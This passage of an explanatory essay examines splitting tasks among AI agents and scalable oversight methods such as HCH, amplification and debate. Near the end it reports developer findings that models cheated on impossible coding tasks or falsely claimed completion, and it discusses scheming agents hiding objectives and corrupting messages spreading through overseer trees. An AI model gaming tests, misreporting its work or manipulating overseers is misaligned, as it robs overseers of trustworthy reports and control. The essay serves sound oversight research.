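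Zheng and colleagues give reasons for keeping the original request in view, for instance that an agent may forget an early formatting instruction by the time it edits the file. On 104 tasks, they tested the effects of splitting up the work and of the final check, but they didn't test a version without the original request in view.

| Version | Score out of 100 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.1 | 27.6 minutes |
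| Splitting only | 80.4 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 80.4 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 82.1 | 53.6 minutes |

Checking the result against the original request raised the score as much as splitting the task did and took far less extra time. In one case, the subtask for editing a set of slides failed, and the final check revealed that the file was missing, so the agent produced it. But only nine of the 104 tasks needed repairs in the full version, and three of those still failed the check afterwards. The simplest version also beat the full one on 12 tasks.

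### A sentence costs less than a history

Telling every agent the aim takes much less text than telling every agent everything. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the goal took up one sentence of each agent's instructions. Each agent read only the previous move, so the agents read about a million moves in total, multiplied by the number of votes. If each agent had also read all the earlier moves, the total would have been about 550 billion, because the history grows with every step.

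Giving an agent more text can also make its answers worse. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier research that models become less reliable as their context gets longer, which is one reason they kept each agent's context short. This problem may have affected the VAT agents that saw the whole case and chose the wrong country, and it probably affected the models that answered questions less accurately when given extra search results.

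Splitting the work doesn't always save money, though. Five VAT workers used 40% more tokens than one coordinated worker and took 50% longer, because every handover needed its own instructions and most steps had to wait for earlier ones. OneDayAgent limits the cost of a long history by summarising its older parts. It did so on 35 of the 104 tasks, and tasks with more rounds of summarising didn't score noticeably worse.

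### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compared otherwise identical agents that were given the aim, the full context or neither. The closest test is still the 2021 trial by Wu and colleagues, in which summaries answered more questions about a book when every summariser was given the question. That trial used a much weaker model and had no third group that was given the whole book.

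A direct comparison would keep the model, the tools and the division of work the same. Some agents would receive only their subtask, others would also receive a sentence about the aim, and the rest would see everything. The purpose of each task would have to affect what a good answer contains, which rules out the Towers of Hanoi and VAT. The subscription review would be suitable, because an agent told only to convert the contracts to monthly costs could do so perfectly and leave out the renewal dates. The experiment would show how often one sentence about renewals makes the agent include them, and whether the full files help further.

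## Can AI systems be supervised by splitting up such judgments?

A manager who reads an agent's subscription review can still notice that next week's renewal is missing. Scalable oversight deals with harder cases, in which people must supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Many proposals split the evaluation into parts that a person can judge. Researchers disagree about whether that can work when the parts include questions like whether a finding is relevant or a risk is acceptable.

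### A person who can consult copies of themselves

The most ambitious proposal is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of iterated amplification. In HCH, a person who receives a question can put subquestions to a machine. The machine answers each one exactly as that person would if they had the machine too, so answering a subquestion can involve asking further subquestions, without limit. Nobody could build this, but iterated amplification is meant to approximate it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described HCH as one model of a good answer, namely what a person would say with more time to think and more resources.

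Subtasks in HCH can include context. The person at the top can ask "Is the flood record relevant to a clinic whose patients come by bus?" and can tell the copy who does the accounts to use a rate of €10 an hour. The copies also share the asker's values and habits, so they are more likely than a stranger to guess what the asker meant.

A well-written subquestion still can't include a result that nobody has yet, such as the €200,000 for raising the road. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews several ways to deal with this. A worker can send follow-up questions to a copy that has already answered. A worker who doesn't know which unit to use can look at the tasks above their own to see which is most helpful. In a third scheme, every worker's page stays open after the answer goes out. If the hydrologist's answer changes, the program marks the accountant's page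 as stale and gives it to someone to revise. This would have caught the accountant's error. But a program has to decide which page needs attention next, because each worker sees only one.

### How much can one person read?

Adding context to every subquestion soon gives workers more than they can read. Ought's taxonomy allows each worker 15 minutes, which is too little time to read a list of a million items, let alone sort it. It solves this with pointers, labels that stand for material the worker hasn't opened. A worker told to sort "#1" can pass the label to other workers without opening it, or open it and find one item and a pointer to the rest. Similarly, a worker can start on a book with its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

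Pointers let a group handle more material than any one member could read, but a worker still has to decide which pointers to open. If "#2" points to a land registry memo and the question is about floods, the label doesn't show that the memo explains the parcel number in the flood record.

Ought also worried that a whole computation could go wrong in ways no worker could see from their own part, even if every worker acted sensibly on what they saw. One remedy is to let workers inspect the entire tree of questions and answers. But they would have to inspect it in small pieces, and Ought suspected that this was circular, because a group that could reason well about a huge computation in this way might not have needed the remedy.

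How much each person may read also affects how safe the system is. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) identified two kinds of human overseer in Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a limited set. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converted this range to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image. The question about the flood record and the bus has 13 words, so just stating the purpose puts it over the lower figure.

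The limit is this tight for security. Some messages might corrupt whoever reads them, for instance through blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, and a corrupted copy could pass the message on to others. If the set of messages is small enough, designers have some hope of verifying that none of them would corrupt a reader.

Low-bandwidth oversight limits how much judgment the overseer can use. Saunders points out that because the overseer sees only a finite set of possible messages, a table of their responses to each one could replace them. Anyone who doubts that such a table could help with a task should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. People who see a whole task use knowledge that they can't put into words, and a translator who sees only a few words at a time translates worse. High-bandwidth oversight keeps this knowledge but leaves overseers open to manipulation.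 Someone who defends HCH by pointing to human common sense therefore can't also claim the security of the low-bandwidth version.

Saunders describes a split that looks natural but is dangerous, in which an assistant divides "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The worker who answers the second question optimises for whatever the first worker wrote down. If the description of the council's values mentions short journeys but not a dislike of debt, the second worker may recommend borrowing heavily for a better site. A worker who still had the original question would have a reason to check with the council first.

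### What can companies teach us about HCH?

Critics of HCH accept that many problems can be split up well. Factories divide manufacturing into small jobs, and competitive markets divide production among firms that know little about each other. But a general method of supervision has to handle whatever subproblems come up. If people can't split one of them without missing something crucial, the final answer may be wrong. The risk grows with the number of subproblems, as it did with the ten contractors who all had to finish on time.

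Much of the critics' evidence comes from ordinary work. One engineer recalled that on teams of about ten, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else until they all understood much of the whole project. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was realising that the users needed something slightly different. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it instead.

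Ought's volunteers had a similar experience when they took turns of a few minutes on one programming puzzle and passed on written notes. By one participant's account, people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. But each person inherited the whole task, so this is weak evidence about what people could do with well-chosen subquestions. A supporter of splitting up problems who had predicted the poor result blamed the short turns and was more hopeful about half-hour turns.

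Defenders reply that evidence from companies may not apply to HCH. Economists usually explain firms' inefficiencies by the different interests of the people in them, but copies of one person want the same things. Companies also have to economise on managers, whereas HCH has unlimited free labour. In an AI version, designers could work out a good way to cooperate once, and every copy could then use it.

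The critics answer that conflicting interests are only part of the problem. Prices carry information even among people who share a goal, as the infection charge did for housemates who trusted each other. Credit for success also carries information, because even if nobody wants a bonus, a team needs to know which contribution made a product work to decide what to do more of.

The theory of teams supports the critics. Members of a team all want the same result by definition, yet the clinic and the hospital both kept the old record format. Unlimited labour would help, since the managers could have agreed to change the format by exchanging a few messages, and a large enough group of copies could work out almost any price. But it wouldn't give the person at the top more time to read the replies.

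A very large group might also pass the most persuasive messages to the top, whether or not they are true, even if every worker is trying to help. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per worker, the system approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Suppose a few of them ignore their subtask and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If each worker above passes on the messages that seem convincing, the most persuasive ones will reach the top. The danger is smaller if workers can test many of the claims by experiment, but no experiment shows whether a tradeoff is acceptable.

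An unsplittable problem is more serious when nobody notices it. A copy that can't answer a subproblem may say so, which makes the system less capable. Saunders stresses that Christiano doesn't claim his approach could solve every problem a person can solve. It aims for an agent as capable as some known but unsafe machine-learning method. But if workers split a subproblem badly without noticing, the system becomes unsafe.

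### Working out what to ask

Someone had to realise that the low road mattered before the clerk could ask about it. People seldom divide a hard problem all at once. They ask a question, learn from the answer and then think of a better question. For example, someone who needs a microphone for a video call may consider several ways to get one before realising that their phone has one, and only then ask whether the call will run on the phone.

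This leads to an objection that doesn't depend on how companies behave. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding of a problem by a fraction *c* of what they already understand, because people who understand more ask better questions. After *t* questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + *c*)ᵗ.

A worker in HCH may get an excellent answer to each question but has time for only a few. If each answer increases the worker's understanding by 10%, 20 questions multiply it by 6.7. Someone who thinks alone for years gets much less from each question, perhaps 0.01%, but 100,000 questions multiply their understanding by about 22,000. If some problems need more understanding than a worker can build up in one short session, perfect answers to every subquestion won't be enough.

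The worker can ask a copy what to ask next, but must first put into words everything learned so far, because the best next question depends on all of it. Finding the ideal question may also be nearly as hard as solving the problem. The formula is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If a single answer from a large group of copies could double the worker's understanding, 20 questions would multiply it by about a million. Even so, HCH can't easily delegate the job of splitting a problem, because whoever does it has to understand the problem first.

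### Letting an opponent choose what to examine

Someone who already understands a problem has an easier task, because they only have to explain the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that takes advantage of this. Two AI agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against each other, and one's gain is the other's loss.

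Saunders quotes Christiano's description of a small version of the game. Two debaters disagree about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When the other objects, the first makes the simpler claim that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily.

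The pixel matters in this game because the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to it, so the judge never has to work out its relevance. If the pixel is as the first debater described it, the objection fails, and the opponent has chosen not to dispute anything else. Barnes explained the principle on AXRP using a tree of claims. If the debaters search the tree for a flaw and the claim they end on is sound, the judge can be confident in the whole tree.

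That confidence depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws. Suppose half of all arguments contain a flaw, and the judge always recognises a flaw when shown one. If the opponent finds 90% of the flaws, the chance that an argument is flawed falls from 50% to 9% when the final claim is sound. If the opponent finds only 10% of them, it falls only to 47%. Researchers working on debate came to see this as a serious practical problem, because an honest debater may know that the opponent's conclusion is false but be unable to tell which of many claims contains the lie.

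Debate could help with some of the relevance problems that the clerk couldn't solve. A debater who has read both the flood record and the memo about parcel numbers has a reason to present them together, since doing so wins the argument. A debater who can write freely could also point out that a step was missing, which the opposing expert in Ought's trial couldn't do because replies were limited to quotations.

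The judge's task is harder when the dispute is about the connection between claims. Suppose a long proof includes the line

*x*² + *x* + 1 = (*x* + ½)² + ¾.

A judge who remembers school algebra can check a line of algebra in a proof without understanding the rest. But the proof also depends on the claim that its lines together establish the theorem. If the opponent challenges that claim, school algebra may no longer be enough. The debaters can choose to argue about whether a line is correct or whether it supports the conclusion.

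A dispute about the clinic could end at a similar point. If the debaters disagree about whether the bus uses the low road, the judge can check one line of a timetable. But if they agree on every fact and disagree about whether a shorter journey is worth six days of flooding a year, no document would settle it. The debaters can identify the question on which the decision depends, but to answer it the judge has to know what the council wants and how much it would give up to get it. Even the basic instruction to reward "useful" information assumes that the judge knows what the information is for.

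### When a stated purpose isn't enough

Bowkis and colleagues discuss safety assessments in which relevance is hard to judge even when the judge knows the purpose, which is to find out whether the next AI agent is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely test this by giving the agent a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Someone then has to decide how relevant such an experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming.

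The hydrologist could judge the flood record after hearing one sentence about the bus. Here the subtask already includes that kind of context, but experts may still disagree because they don't know how far a result from an artificial case applies to a more capable system. If they misjudge the experiment's importance, any assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues describe research tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard that experts can apply reliably. A fuzzy task has no such standard, though people may still do it well, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether,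 and polling more physicists wouldn't have corrected the error.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate and iterated amplification, assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on every subtask. They doubt that this will hold for AI safety research. They think splitting can still help as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole, but how often that is true remains an open question for them.

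Splitting up the judgment about the model organism experiment may or may not make it easier. A reviewer might ask whether the model really had the fault, whether its training resembled that of the next agent, and whether the next agent would behave differently if it recognised the test. The first two questions seem easier than the original. The third could be just as hard, because the assessment is meant to detect agents that hide their objectives.

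Easier subtasks may not be enough either. Suppose reviewers judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time. If they split it into five parts and must get every part right, then by the same arithmetic as for the contractors, they would need to judge each part correctly about 93% of the time to do as well, unless someone can catch and correct the mistakes.

Training an AI agent to make these judgments from human verdicts doesn't avoid the difficulty, because an agent that learns from reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, by default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch many errors like these today because they can check whether code works, but they have no similar check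 for a claim that an experiment is highly relevant.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for anyone else. Non-experts would reach a verdict using a method such as debate, and experts would then grade it. This would show whether a judge who sees only the disputed point can tell that it matters, at least in fields where experts know the answer.

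Critics of splitting expect such tests to go badly because people already face similar problems at work. For example, a business owner who doesn't know how contracts work and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants would usually write a worse contract together than an owner who was also an expert in contract law. This may be partly because two people exchange what they know slowly, and an AI adviser with time for hundreds of questions might narrow the gap. A fair test would need a grader who understood both the owner's business and the law, since a lawyer who knew only the law could approve a valid contract that was useless to the owner.
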